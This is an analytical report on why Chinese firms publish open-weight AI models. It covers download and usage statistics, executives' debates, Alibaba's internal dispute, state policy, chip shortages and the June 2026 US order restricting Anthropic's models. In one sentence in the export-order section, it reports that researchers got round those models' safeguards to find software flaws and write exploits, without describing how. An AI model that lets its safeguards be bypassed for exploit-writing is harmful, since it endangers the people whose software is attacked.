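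Moonshot would lose money on the deal if most of the host's customers would otherwise have bought from Moonshot directly. Let *s* be the share who would have done so and *m* the profit Moonshot makes on each dollar of its own sales. For every dollar the host takes in, Moonshot gains

0.30 − *s* × *m*.

If half the customers would have come to Moonshot and its profit margin is 40 percent, it gives up 20 cents to earn 30. If it has no spare chips, it couldn't have served those customers anyway, so *s* is zero and it keeps all 30 cents. Under the old licence, Moonshot earned nothing instead of 30 cents, so it gained only if the publicity brought in enough new customers of its own.

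### Downloads

Longpre and colleagues found that, among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers received 17.1 percent of Hugging Face downloads and American developers 15.8 percent, the first time China had led. They counted at most one download per user per day and ignored models with fewer than 200 downloads. Both countries' shares are low because the study covers every kind of model, including image and speech models, and counts volunteers separately. Models from unaffiliated users received 33.8 percent of downloads, and those from international online groups received 23.8 percent. If a volunteer group repackages a Qwen model, downloads of that version are credited to the group.

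*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 language models from established developers. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, about 56 percent of the total, and American models had 723 million, about 35 percent. These figures include repeated downloads by automatic software tests, which often use small models. Hugging Face's spring 2026 report put the Chinese share at 41 percent, according to Lv.

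The method can even change which company leads. DeepSeek had about twice Qwen's share in the study by Longpre and colleagues. In Lambert and Brand's count, Qwen had 942 million downloads by March 2026, while DeepSeek had 128 million by January. The two studies cover different periods, but repeated downloads of small Qwen models probably also explain part of the difference.

China's industry ministry reports more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models worldwide. People's Daily published the figure in November 2026 without explaining how the ministry arrived at it. Alibaba counted about 3 billion downloads of all its Qwen models across Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hosting site. The ministry may have included more websites, more kinds of models and repeated downloads, but outsiders can't check.

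### Derivatives and tokens

Qwen's share of new derivative models on Hugging Face rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026, when all Chinese models together had 70 percent. For these figures, Lambert and Brand identified each derivative's base model from its label and left out simple format conversions and anything with five downloads or fewer. Estimates of the total number of Qwen derivatives range from over 100,000 in Luong's paper in March to over 300,000 in Alibaba's own count in August. None of these counts include models that companies fine-tune privately.

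Tokens measure how much people use a model. The usual source for token counts is OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can reach many companies' models through one API. Among the ten most-used open models there, the Chinese share of tokens rose from 2.8 percent to 72.7 percent in the 14 months to January 2026. The Chinese share of all OpenRouter traffic is smaller because that total includes closed models. It was nearly 30 percent in late 2025, according to a study that Kotasthane and colleagues cite. In the week of 9 to 15 November 2026, Chinese models processed 119.1 trillion tokens on OpenRouter. According to People's Daily, it was their 29th week in first place.

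Longpre and colleagues chose not to use OpenRouter because it has a limited range of models and users and favours models with no API elsewhere. Its data also leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Alibaba, or that run models on their own servers. The Chinese models' 119.1 trillion tokens a week come to about 17 trillion a day, while People's Daily puts daily token use in China alone at over 500 trillion, about thirty times as much.

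Rankings by downloads, derivatives and tokens can also differ because people use small and large models differently. Many people download small models to run or fine-tune on their own computers. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models from Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, Mistral, Nvidia and OpenAI combined. But a host can download a large model once and serve it to thousands of customers. MiMo-V2-Flash, a large model that Xiaomi released in December 2025, had 27.2 percent of open-model tokens on OpenRouter a month later without a comparable number of downloads. DeepSeek led with 31.1 percent, mostly from a few large models.

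Lambert and Brand therefore also compare models of similar size. They divide a model's downloads a certain number of days after release by those of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same age:

relative adoption = model's downloads ÷ downloads of the tenth-ranked model.

Chinese models have the most downloads overall, but some American models do better within their size class. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored about 20 after 180 days. Z.ai's GLM-5 scored 20 after 30 days, but DeepSeek V3.2 never reached 1.

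### Who pays for the training?

Popularity doesn't pay for training. Longpre and colleagues cite research that found closed models had 80 percent of usage and 95 percent of revenue. Open-model developers also have to share their small part of the revenue with hosts. If a developer received 30 percent of hosts' sales, hosts would have to sell about $670 million worth of access to cover a $200 million training bill before a newer model replaced the old one.

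Yang made a similar objection in March 2024, before Moonshot published any Kimi weights. He said that if he had a leading model, open-sourcing it would probably be irrational, and that laggards were more likely to do it. Moonshot began publishing its models when it was behind, which fits his argument. His argument also suggests that Moonshot would have less reason to continue if it took the lead.

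Training may cost less than $200 million for some companies. DeepSeek reported spending $294,000 to train R1, though this covered only the reasoning stage, not the much more expensive base model. A little-known company may also lose very little by publishing its weights. Moonshot, for example, had already tried selling a closed model, and few people wanted it.

Investors are covering much of the cost for now. Moonshot raised more than $2 billion in May 2026 and hoped to raise another $3 billion by listing in Hong Kong.

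## How have Chinese technology executives argued over open and closed models?

Chinese executives were arguing about open models in 2024, before DeepSeek-R1 made such models popular. The best-known critic was Robin Li, founder and chief executive of Baidu, which later released some of its own models openly. The executives argued mostly about money, quality and staff, and hardly anyone mentioned misuse.

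### Robin Li and Zhou Hongyi, April 2024

On 11 April 2024, Li told Baidu's staff that open-source language models had little significance. *Open-Source AI Models Are Relatively Insignificant, Baidu's Li Says* (Liu, 2024) reports his view that those on the market were often small and untested at scale. He also rejected the comparison with Linux and Android. Outside programmers can read and improve that software, he argued, but nobody can look at a model's weights and tell "why the parameters are the way they are" (TechNode, 2024). He said open models did not work like the Chinese image of joint effort, in which everyone gathers firewood for the same fire.

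His second argument was that "being closed source allows us to make money," and that only a company that makes money can attract computing power and talent. He added that a closed model must cost less to run and answer faster than an open one of the same ability, according to Futu's *Li Yanhong's internal speech revealed* (Li Yanhong is his Chinese name). He may have been thinking of scale, since a company that serves many customers can keep its chips busier than a customer who runs a private copy.

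Baidu had a lead to protect. It launched its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 and claimed more than 100 million users by the end of that year, according to Fortune (2025). It also sold tools for building applications on its closed model.

At a Harvard forum the same month, Zhou Hongyi, chief executive of the cybersecurity company 360, called the claim that open models were inferior "nonsense". Many people took this as a reply to Li, according to Caixin's *In Depth* (2024). Caixin also described a designer in Zhejiang province who had found closed models too expensive and too risky. He installed Alibaba's open Qwen-72B and found it as accurate as the closed ones. Zhou Jingren, chief technology officer of Alibaba's cloud business, said his company wanted to build an open ecosystem instead of keeping its models to itself. Alibaba also hoped that this would help it sell cloud services.

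Li's claim about cost looked doubtful within weeks. In May 2024 DeepSeek published V2 and charged 1 yuan per million tokens. According to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, this was about a seventieth of the price of GPT-4 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model, and a seventh of the price of Meta's open Llama 3 70B. ByteDance cut the price of its flagship to match, and other large companies, including Baidu, followed. These models differed in ability, so this isn't quite the comparison Li had in mind. But the price gap between V2 and Llama, both open models, suggests that a model's design affects its price more than whether its weights are public.

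Li was more accurate about quality, but not about the trend. In September 2024, he said that China was unlikely to narrow its gap with the United States, partly because open models were inefficient (Sun, 2024, *Gap Between AI Development in China and that in the U.S*). Closed American models have stayed ahead since then, but by Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open model's lag at release roughly halved between January 2025 and November 2026.

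His point about outside contributions has held up best. Even Moonshot's Yang Zhilin, who publishes his models, said in 2025 that doing so does not improve the base model. Chinese laboratories learn from each other's technical reports, but a company could publish those reports without releasing the weights.

### Liang Wenfeng's interview, July 2024

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave the fullest early defence of open release in an interview with Waves, part of the Chinese business publisher 36Kr. ChinaTalk later translated the interview. The interviewer asked how DeepSeek could protect itself if it gave away its inventions. One of them, multi-head latent attention, cut a model's memory use to between 5 and 13 percent of what the usual design needed, and competitors could copy it as soon as they read the paper.

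Liang replied that "moats created by closed source are temporary" and that others were catching up with OpenAI even though it kept its models closed. He said DeepSeek's advantage was its staff, who learned by doing the work and formed a culture that could keep innovating. Copying takes time and money even without secrets, he argued. He also said that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing, and that researchers enjoy seeing others follow their work.

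Liang expected AI companies to specialise, with DeepSeek making the underlying models and other companies building products on them. When the interviewer pointed out that OpenAI and the French company Mistral had both moved from open to closed, he said, "We will not change to closed source."

R1 soon supported his first point, since it came only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. But a temporary lead can be valuable. Closed models continued to earn most of the industry's revenue, and a company that stays a few months ahead can charge more.

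Liang could also afford to ignore this income. His hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for DeepSeek, and he told Waves that money had never been the problem, only the American ban on advanced chips. He had no plans to raise money in the short term. Two years later he was asking investors for billions of dollars, which made his promise of open release harder to keep.

### Baidu changes course

Baidu's behaviour fits Yang's view that laggards are more likely than leaders to publish their models. It defended closed models when it had a head start and began to open its own after DeepSeek and others had caught up.

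Li was cautious in public in February 2025, a few weeks after R1. In Dubai on 11 February, he said that companies still had to invest in chips, data centres and cloud infrastructure, even though DeepSeek's model had raised doubts about competitors' spending (Fan, 2025, *No time for domestic AI to rest on laurels*). When Baidu published its results later that month, he no longer argued that closed models were better. He said that models become valuable only when they solve real problems at scale, "no matter open source or close source", the TMTPost journalist Li (2025) reported.

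The results suggest a commercial reason for the change. Baidu's advertising revenue had fallen 7 percent from a year earlier, while its AI cloud revenue had grown 26 percent. Popular free models can help a company sell cloud computing, as Alibaba had already found.

In June 2025 Baidu published the weights of ERNIE 4.5. The reversal was partial, because the company kept the next generation, ERNIE 5.0, closed and built it into its own products. Baidu could win over developers with the older, open models and still charge for the newest. It therefore still followed Li's 2024 argument about making money when handling its best model, even after he had stopped making that argument in public.

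Moonshot's first Kimi model and Z.ai's 2024 flagship had also been closed. Managers at both companies said they switched mainly because open release brought them attention and trust, especially abroad. By March 2026 Yang had gone further, telling the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing, that open models such as Kimi K2.5 were becoming a new standard, according to GMT8 Press' *Kimi Yang Zhilin* (2026). As evidence, he said that hardware makers often have to run open models to prove how fast their products are. Even if he is right, hardware makers don't pay Moonshot for using its models this way.

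### Liang's meeting with investors, May 2026

In May 2026 Liang spent about four hours answering questions from investors in DeepSeek's first outside funding round. A Chinese transcript leaked in July. The financial site Gelonghui hosts a copy with a note that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it, and Bloomberg could not verify it. But Bloomberg's reporters heard that DeepSeek had suspended a second funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of what he had told investors (Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*). This makes the transcript more likely to be at least roughly accurate.

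Liang's main pledge, to keep releasing open models, has better support. Bloomberg reported in May, two months before the leak, that he was telling investors the same thing, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek founder declares AGI as the goal as $10bn funding round advances*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most things a person can. The details below come only from the transcript.

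Liang said DeepSeek would probably publish even its strongest model, because he saw no benefit in keeping it closed. He also said the company runs the same model it publishes and doesn't keep a better one for its own customers.

He then gave a commercial argument that he had not made in 2024. AI might one day account for 10 percent of the economy, he said, and no company could keep that much for itself. One that wanted 5 percent of world output would lose to one that was content with 1 percent. DeepSeek therefore aims for what he called a reasonable profit and sets its API prices so that new servers pay for themselves in ten months. He described this as a sixfold profit, apparently because he expects Nvidia chips to last about five years:

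60 months of use ÷ 10 months to recover the cost = 6.

At that price, Liang said, other companies that host DeepSeek's models can't make money, because they can't run them as cheaply. He thought Alibaba's or Tencent's costs were several times higher than DeepSeek's. If DeepSeek wanted a hundredfold profit, a host with twenty times its costs could undercut it, and open release would hurt DeepSeek.

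This is close to Li's old claim that the developer can run a model more cheaply than anyone else, but Liang thinks the developer keeps that advantage even after publishing the model. DeepSeek's own figures partly support the sixfold profit. In February 2025 the company put R1's daily API revenue at $562,027 and its profit margin at 545 percent, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, so revenue was about 6.5 times cost. The claim about other hosts is harder to check. On Liang's figures, a host with three times DeepSeek's costs would still make a profit at DeepSeek's price.

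A low price also doesn't require open weights, since ByteDance matched DeepSeek's price in 2024 with a closed model. Liang's reason for publishing the weights had more to do with his staff. He told the investors that open release was part of the vision that held the company together, and that keeping the team together was its only core interest. Yet respect from other researchers was apparently not enough to keep everyone, because he also said that stock options from the funding round had greatly reduced the risk of people leaving.

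So far DeepSeek has kept the promise Liang made in 2024. It has released all its models since R1 under the permissive MIT licence, according to ChinaTalk. The company raised $7 billion in its first funding round, which closed in June, and has begun preparing for a stock-market listing. Shareholders who want higher profits than Liang does could put more pressure on DeepSeek to break the promise than competitors have.

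### Why ByteDance kept Doubao closed

ByteDance has published some specialised models but keeps Doubao, its main model family, closed. Liang cited the company as an example when he spoke to investors. He asked what it gained from this and said he could see no benefit.

ByteDance's position suggests an answer, though this is an inference, not the company's own explanation. Start-ups publish weights to become known, reach customers and use other companies' chips. ByteDance already had hundreds of millions of app users and more hardware than the start-ups. Liang said Huawei had allocated about 16,000 of its new AI chips to DeepSeek, while the large internet companies might get more than 100,000. According to ChinaTalk, he probably meant ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.

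ByteDance would therefore gain less from publishing Doubao than Moonshot gained from publishing its own models, and competitors could offer Doubao in their own apps. Liang said that DeepSeek did not lose users when Tencent, which has far more users, put DeepSeek's open model into its own products in 2025. But he also said that DeepSeek had made little effort to win users and at one point hardly wanted to keep them. ByteDance's business depends on its users, so it has much more to lose. Keeping its models closed also lets ByteDance control access, as it did when it paused the rollout of Seedance.

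### The dispute inside Alibaba

Chinese media reported in January 2026 that, within Alibaba, the technical team wanted to release weights in full, while management gave more importance to API revenue. Cheung and Wang, citing a report in The Paper, a Shanghai news site, suggest that this disagreement may have contributed to Zhou Jingren's departure as chief technology officer of the cloud business. If he did give up that post, he stayed involved in the AI work, since a senior researcher was still reporting to him in March.

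On 4 March, Lin Junyang, who had led Qwen's technical work since 2022, announced his departure on X: "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen" (Caixin, *In Profile*, 2026). His team had published four small Qwen3.5 models two days earlier. The head of post-training, the later stage in which a developer teaches a model to follow instructions and solve problems, left the same day as Lin.

Lin's farewell message gave no reason for leaving, and the evidence is mixed on whether the departure was a defeat for the supporters of open release. Alibaba was planning to split the Qwen team into several independent units, which would have left Lin with fewer people to manage. It had also hired Zhou Hao, a former senior researcher at Google, for important work on the models. CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026) connects these changes to the company's attempt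 to work out how open release affected its API sales. An insider quoted in Yicai's *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says* instead blamed Alibaba's habit of setting internal teams to compete on the same project. Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* cites the reorganisation, fights over resources and pressure to make money.

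The disagreement over revenue was probably real, but it was only one of several possible reasons for his departure. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, tried to reassure staff on 5 March, writing in an internal email that the company would "continue to adhere to its open-source model strategy".

Alibaba's strategy already accommodated management's view. The company had kept its top Qwen models closed since late 2025, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, months before Lin resigned. In August 2026 it published one of them under a licence with revenue-sharing terms for large hosts, then kept the next one closed. This compromise kept small models open, as the researchers wanted, while giving managers top models to sell.

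Download counts support the researchers' case that open release wins developers, but they don't show how many of those developers would have paid, which was management's question. Google's open models had 418 million downloads on Hugging Face in 2026 and Meta's had 227 million, according to Fortune (2026), which took the figures from a mid-August report. Alibaba's own, broader count for Qwen was about seven times Google's figure.

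ChinaTalk argued in April 2026 that money was also why Z.ai had kept a new model closed. Investors from the Gulf had put about $100 million into Z.ai and MiniMax, compared with roughly $15 billion into OpenAI and Anthropic. The gap seems to support Li's claim that closed companies attract the money for computing power, though the American companies also had stronger models and richer customers. Two months later DeepSeek, an open developer, raised $7 billion.

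### Misuse

In the press reports of April 2024, Li objected to open models over cost and quality. Zhou Hongyi's reply was also about quality, although he runs a cybersecurity company. Liang did not discuss misuse in his 2024 interview, and ChinaTalk notes that the dangers of AGI never came up in his four hours with investors. Yet he did talk about how powerful the technology might become, and he expects future models to learn continually and then develop their own successors. He also said he would probably publish his strongest model, and no investor asked whether the two plans were compatible.

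A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang in an interview on 17 July 2026 that publishing the weights of China's most advanced models adds little risk. The engineer argued that most people don't have the computing power to run such large models on a scale that would threaten China's national security, and that the United States does but already has stronger models.

This argument is reasonable when applied to rival states but weaker for criminals, who may need only a few useful answers and can rent access from a host instead of buying the hardware. It also doesn't cover the many smaller models that run on a single computer. The engineer was talking about threats to China, but anyone in the world can download the weights.

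## What does the Chinese state gain at home from open weights?

Chinese companies publish weights mainly to win customers, investors and engineers. The government has other reasons to welcome the practice, since free models can help spread AI through factories, hospitals and local government, and a foreign supplier can't switch them off. Observers disagree about how far officials planned this.

### The "AI+" plan

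In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, told every ministry and province to bring AI into six fields, including science, industry, public welfare and government. *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), or the "AI+" plan, sets a target for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The plan doesn't define this rate. Its list of smart devices includes AI phones, connected cars and home appliances, so consumer purchases could meet much of the target even if factories change little.

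The State Council, China's cabinet, wants manufacturers to use AI at every stage from design to daily operation. It also wants hospitals to use AI to help with diagnosis, and officials to use it for paperwork, public tenders and running cities. The State Council's plan lists open source as one of eight supporting measures, alongside data, computing power and training. It promises to help communities that share models, tools and datasets, and encourages universities to count open-source work towards students' credits and lecturers' assessments. The plan does not require companies to publish their weights. A later plan for manufacturing, translated in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, adds the goals of 1,000 exemplary companies for others to copy and a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem.

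Open weights suit this programme because most of its jobs don't need the best model. A hospital or parts factory can download a small model without paying a licence fee and fine-tune it for one task. Luong, who wrote the paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, estimates that this takes days, compared with months to build a model from scratch. Luong also cites Nvidia researchers who argue that small models can handle most of the routine steps in an AI agent's work at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of a frontier model.

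### The five-year plan of 2026

The national five-year plan approved in March 2026 extends the "AI+" programme to 2030. It mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the 2021 plan, according to Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). Open source gets much less space. In a passage on the digital economy, the government promises to strengthen the open-source ecosystem and improve how it operates. ChinaTalk points out that this line has no connection to AI. But in the plan's summary of "AI+", the government also promises to speed up work on open-source technology and communities that are open to the world.

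The government was more direct in its annual work report, issued the same month, where it credited Chinese models with leading the global open-source AI ecosystem and promised to support open-source AI communities. Chorzempa notes that the five-year plan still leaves companies such as Alibaba free to close their models.

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, explains in the same DigiChina collection that the government wants organisations to move their computing to large public clouds, which waste less hardware. Open weights work against this part of the plan because they make it easier for organisations to keep running their own small data centres, as Chinese agencies and state-owned companies have tended to do. That habit is why cloud use is lower in China than in the United States, at about 28 percent versus 60 percent according to a state-backed think tank. A hospital that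 runs a model on its own hardware keeps its patient records private, but its chips may sit idle at night when another organisation could have used them.

### Two feedback loops

Luong argues that open models and Chinese industry improve each other through two feedback loops, one digital and one physical. In the digital loop, others refine or specialise a published model, and the better versions attract more users. For example, DeepSeek reported that one of the Qwen models it had trained on R1's output could beat OpenAI's o1-mini. ByteDance fine-tuned another Qwen model to caption videos, and that version became the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025.

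In the physical loop, workplaces supply the training data. A factory installs a model, and its cameras and sensors record what happens on the production line. Engineers use these records to train a better model, which can do harder jobs and so produce more useful records. This takes fairly little computing power, so Luong thinks American chip controls, which target the training of large models, will not stop it.

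Luong's example is a factory in Guangdong province, where AI inspects quality using high-definition cameras connected by 5G. Equipment repair rates fell by 20 percent, and the factory saved more than 1 million yuan (about $140,000) a year. Luong doesn't say what the system cost, so it isn't clear whether the investment paid off. Luong also doesn't name the model, so the case is better evidence for AI inspection than for open weights. The screen maker BOE's factory model is a clearer example of open weights in use.

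Open weights can also interrupt the physical loop. When a factory runs a model on its own computers, the data stays there, and the model's developer learns nothing from it. The factory can improve its own copy, but other factories benefit only if it shares the data or the improved model. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, wrote in People's Daily in April 2025 that China's good data was still "fragmented and scattered" and was holding back Chinese models. To encourage sharing, the finance ministry issued accounting rules in 2023 that let companies list some data as an asset on their balance sheets, which gives them a reason to organise and value it.

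National figures don't yet show that China is ahead in using AI. Microsoft estimated AI adoption in the second half of 2025 at 16.3 percent in China and 28.3 percent in the United States, though its Chinese data was less complete. These figures cover individual users, so they don't show whether Chinese factories are ahead.

### How large is the shortage of computing power?

The government's other aim is to keep AI developing under American sanctions. The table compares Chinese and American resources. Luong collected the figures for spending and training, and Cheung and Wang quote the last estimate from the leaked transcript of Liang Wenfeng's meeting with DeepSeek's investors.

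| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI investment in 2025, large technology companies | at least $350 billion | under $40 billion | about 9 to 1 |
| The same, with Bank of America's estimate for China | at least $350 billion | $98 billion | about 3.6 to 1 |
| Training compute of a leading 2025 model | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Qwen3-Max) | about 33 to 1 |
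| Total computing power, Liang's estimate | 100 | 5 | 20 to 1 |

The spending ratio depends heavily on which companies are counted. The companies Luong names for the lower Chinese figure include Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu but not ByteDance, which has far more hardware than the start-ups. Even by the higher estimate, China spends far less.

Liang told the investors that the shortage put China two years behind. The best open Chinese models trail by only a few months on Raschka's index, so Chinese companies have found ways to compensate for the shortage, including efficient design and possibly distillation from American models. According to Kotasthane and colleagues, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused Moonshot in July 2026 of training Kimi K3 on large amounts of output from Anthropic's Fable.

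Cheung and Wang argue that open release also helps China compensate for its lack of hardware, because developers around the world improve its models. Wang Zhe and Xue Lan, Chinese scholars quoted by Luong, similarly argue that open models let researchers try more approaches and share the cost of development. A company that fine-tunes Qwen doesn't need the chips it would take to train its own base model.

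This offsets only part of the chip shortage. Outside developers mostly produce specialised versions and rarely improve the base model. The companies with the strongest models still train their own, which takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months, and publishing a model does not give them more chips to train the next one.

Running models also requires chips, and the "AI+" plan will increase demand for them if it succeeds. Kotasthane and colleagues explain that a company needs a fixed stock of chips to train a model, but the number it needs to serve the model grows with its users. A mass-market service can need ten to a hundred times as many chips as its developer used for training. Open weights let other companies supply some of these chips, but do little to reduce the computing needed for each answer.

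### Why published weights help Chinese chipmakers

Nvidia's lead depends partly on CUDA, the software that programmers use to run AI on its chips. A model written for CUDA needs adapting before it runs well on a chip from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor. Engineers have to run the model on the new chip, find the slow steps, rewrite them and check that the answers haven't changed. They need the owner's cooperation to do this with a closed model, but any chipmaker can start work on an open-weight model the day it is released.

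Cheung and Wang see this as one of Beijing's main reasons for supporting open weights. If a popular model runs well on several kinds of chip, its users depend less on Nvidia. In the leaked transcript, Liang said that Chinese products were "rapidly dismantling" the advantage CUDA gave Nvidia. He still thought that China could not make enough chips, and that it took four of Huawei's to match one of Nvidia's. At that rate, the 16,000 or so new chips that Huawei had allocated to DeepSeek would do the work of

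16,000 ÷ 4 = 4,000 Nvidia chips.

Kotasthane and colleagues give a more favorable figure for Huawei, putting its chips at about 60 percent of the performance of Nvidia's H100 when running a finished model. At that rate, fewer than two Huawei chips would match one H100. But the H100 is an older chip, and Liang may have been comparing Huawei's products with something newer.

Published weights help American chipmakers too, since Nvidia's engineers can download the same files. And a company with a closed model could give Huawei private access to it. Open release probably matters most to smaller Chinese chipmakers, which would find it harder to get that access.

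### The June 2026 cut-off

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order applied worldwide, and even to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. Anthropic said it could not separate foreigners from Americans at such short notice. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company announced late that Friday that it was disabling both models.

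The government was worried about hacking. Researchers had reportedly found a way round the models' safeguards that let them use the models to discover unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. An unnamed source also said that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos 5, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026). On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted some trusted partners from the licence rule for Mythos 5, but its letter offered no such exemption for Fable 5.

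Chinese customers lost little directly because Anthropic had already cut off users in China. Anthropic put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars, according to ChinaTalk. This time, customers in friendly countries also lost access overnight. Four days before the order, a commentary in Huxiu's *Anthropic发布最强模型Mythos 宣称太危险仅对部分机构开放授权* (2026) had argued that China must keep hold of its "AI sovereignty", noting that even British banks needed approval from Anthropic and the US government to use Mythos.

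The order made such warnings more persuasive. The IT168 journalist Li (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Fable 5 的72小时后禁封，彻底引爆了开源AI？* that no political dispute could shut down a model on a company's own servers. Shares linked to Chinese open-source laboratories rose sharply the following Monday, and MiniMax presented its latest release as a kind of reply to Washington. In *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, Gordon (2026) also expected open models to benefit. These reactions came in the first few days, and Anthropic was selling newer Fable models to the public by the autumn.

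Chinese lawyers were making the same argument before June. Gu Lingyun of Peking University called open weights "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty" at a roundtable held in May by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court. Zhang Huibin, a law professor, and Xu Lei set out the reasoning in a paper that Cheung and Wang summarise. A user of a foreign closed model sends data abroad, can't inspect the system and may lose access at any time. In their view, a Chinese closed model solves the first two problems but not the third.

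The third problem is much less serious with a Chinese supplier, because Beijing has far more power over Alibaba than over Anthropic. Secrecy is a stronger reason to want the weights. Government offices, banks and the armed forces can run an open-weight model on computers with no internet connection, and can test and fine-tune it on classified data without involving the developer.

### Can American law stop published weights?

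The June order worked only because Anthropic still controlled the models. American export rules have also treated published weights differently. A rule issued by the Biden administration in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule two days before it was due to take effect, and Cheung and Wang found no replacement by August 2026. Zhang and Xu conclude that, under American law, a Chinese company that uploads weights to Hugging Face is still simply publishing them.

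The US government can punish the companies instead. It put Z.ai on a trade blacklist in January 2025, but Z.ai published GLM-4.5 six months later and has released more models since. By July 2026, US officials and politicians were discussing a ban on open-weight models from certain countries, or labels showing where a model came from. A ban could stop American companies from hosting Moonshot's Kimi and might force Hugging Face to remove it. That would hurt Moonshot's foreign sales, but a Chinese factory could still download it from ModelScope, a Chinese hosting site.

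The US government may not lack a legal tool for long, either. Mayer Brown describes the June order as unprecedented. The Commerce Department had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely did not count as an export, but then treated access to Anthropic's models as an export. A customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order. If the government could expand its powers that quickly for closed models, it might try to do the same for open ones.

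### Xi Jinping's Shanghai speech

China's leader, Xi Jinping, opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, five weeks after the American order and one day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. He urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing", according to the official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026). Many people took the speech as an endorsement of open weights.

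In context, this is a more limited commitment. The phrase comes from the first of four points, which is about economic growth, and the rest of the passage is about upgrading old industries and developing new ones. Xi did not mention weights or promise that companies would keep releasing their best models. The phrase dates back to the 2017 AI plan and covers more than model weights.

His second point was that AI must be "secure and controllable". He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans to prevent misuse and keep AI "always under human control". In the same passage, he objected to countries that define national security too broadly in AI, apparently a reference to American export controls.

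The Chinese text of Xi's speech (Xi, 2026, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话*) gives security more weight than the English translation does. In the English version, China "lays great emphasis on safety and security", while in the Chinese, Xi said that China has always given development and security equal weight. The English version ends with a general call to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" as AI advances. The Chinese version ends with Xi saying that the faster AI advances, the more precisely governments must judge how strictly to regulate it, and the more promptly they must improve their safeguards against loss of control. This suggests that the government could become less tolerant of open release as models improve, although Xi did not apply the point to open source.

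Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, says "controllable" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. Open weights make AI more controllable in the last sense, because a Chinese user who holds a Chinese model doesn't depend on a foreign company. But they can make it less controllable in the other two senses, because the developer can't recall a model that someone is misusing.

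"Loss of control" is a newer phrase in Xi's speeches, and Arcesati knows of no earlier time he applied it specifically to AI. She thinks it probably refers to AI systems that misbehave, but doubts that Chinese leaders share all of foreign safety researchers' worries about superintelligence. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, noticed that safety was much more prominent than in earlier speeches, where leaders often mentioned it briefly near the end.

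Other specialists drew different conclusions about policy. Schaefer told DigiChina that China was not ready to give up open source, but she expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. Webster compares the speech with Xi's 2014 formula that development is the foundation of security and security is a precondition of development. Webster thinks Chinese leaders know that the two can conflict but insist on both, and that they have not yet decided how to balance them for open models.

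### State strategy or business pressure?

Cheung and Wang, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, call Beijing's support for open weights "a calculated strategy". They argue that it protects China against chip bans, gives Chinese chipmakers models to work with and spreads Chinese technical standards in developing countries. Their evidence, which includes government plans, Xi's speech and articles by Chinese scholars, shows that people close to the government see these benefits. It is weaker evidence that the government caused the releases, and Cheung and Wang say companies would have reasons to publish without any push from Beijing.

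ChinaTalk argued in April 2026 that Chinese companies had released open models mainly for commercial reasons. They had wanted attention after falling behind ChatGPT, and officials began to praise open source once they saw it working. The state had spent hundreds of billions on chips and very little on AI laboratories. Alibaba and Z.ai had just launched closed models because they needed revenue, and ChinaTalk expected Beijing to do little about it.

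The state does give some money. Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have each invested millions in open-source AI, according to Luong, and three inland provinces and regions have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by up to half. Kotasthane and colleagues add that provinces give out vouchers covering 20 to 50 percent of the cost of training a model on rented computers. But the investments are small compared with the roughly $200 million it costs to train one frontier model, or the $47.5 billion that a single national chip fund raised in 2024. Cheap electricity and vouchers also help closed models as much as open ones.

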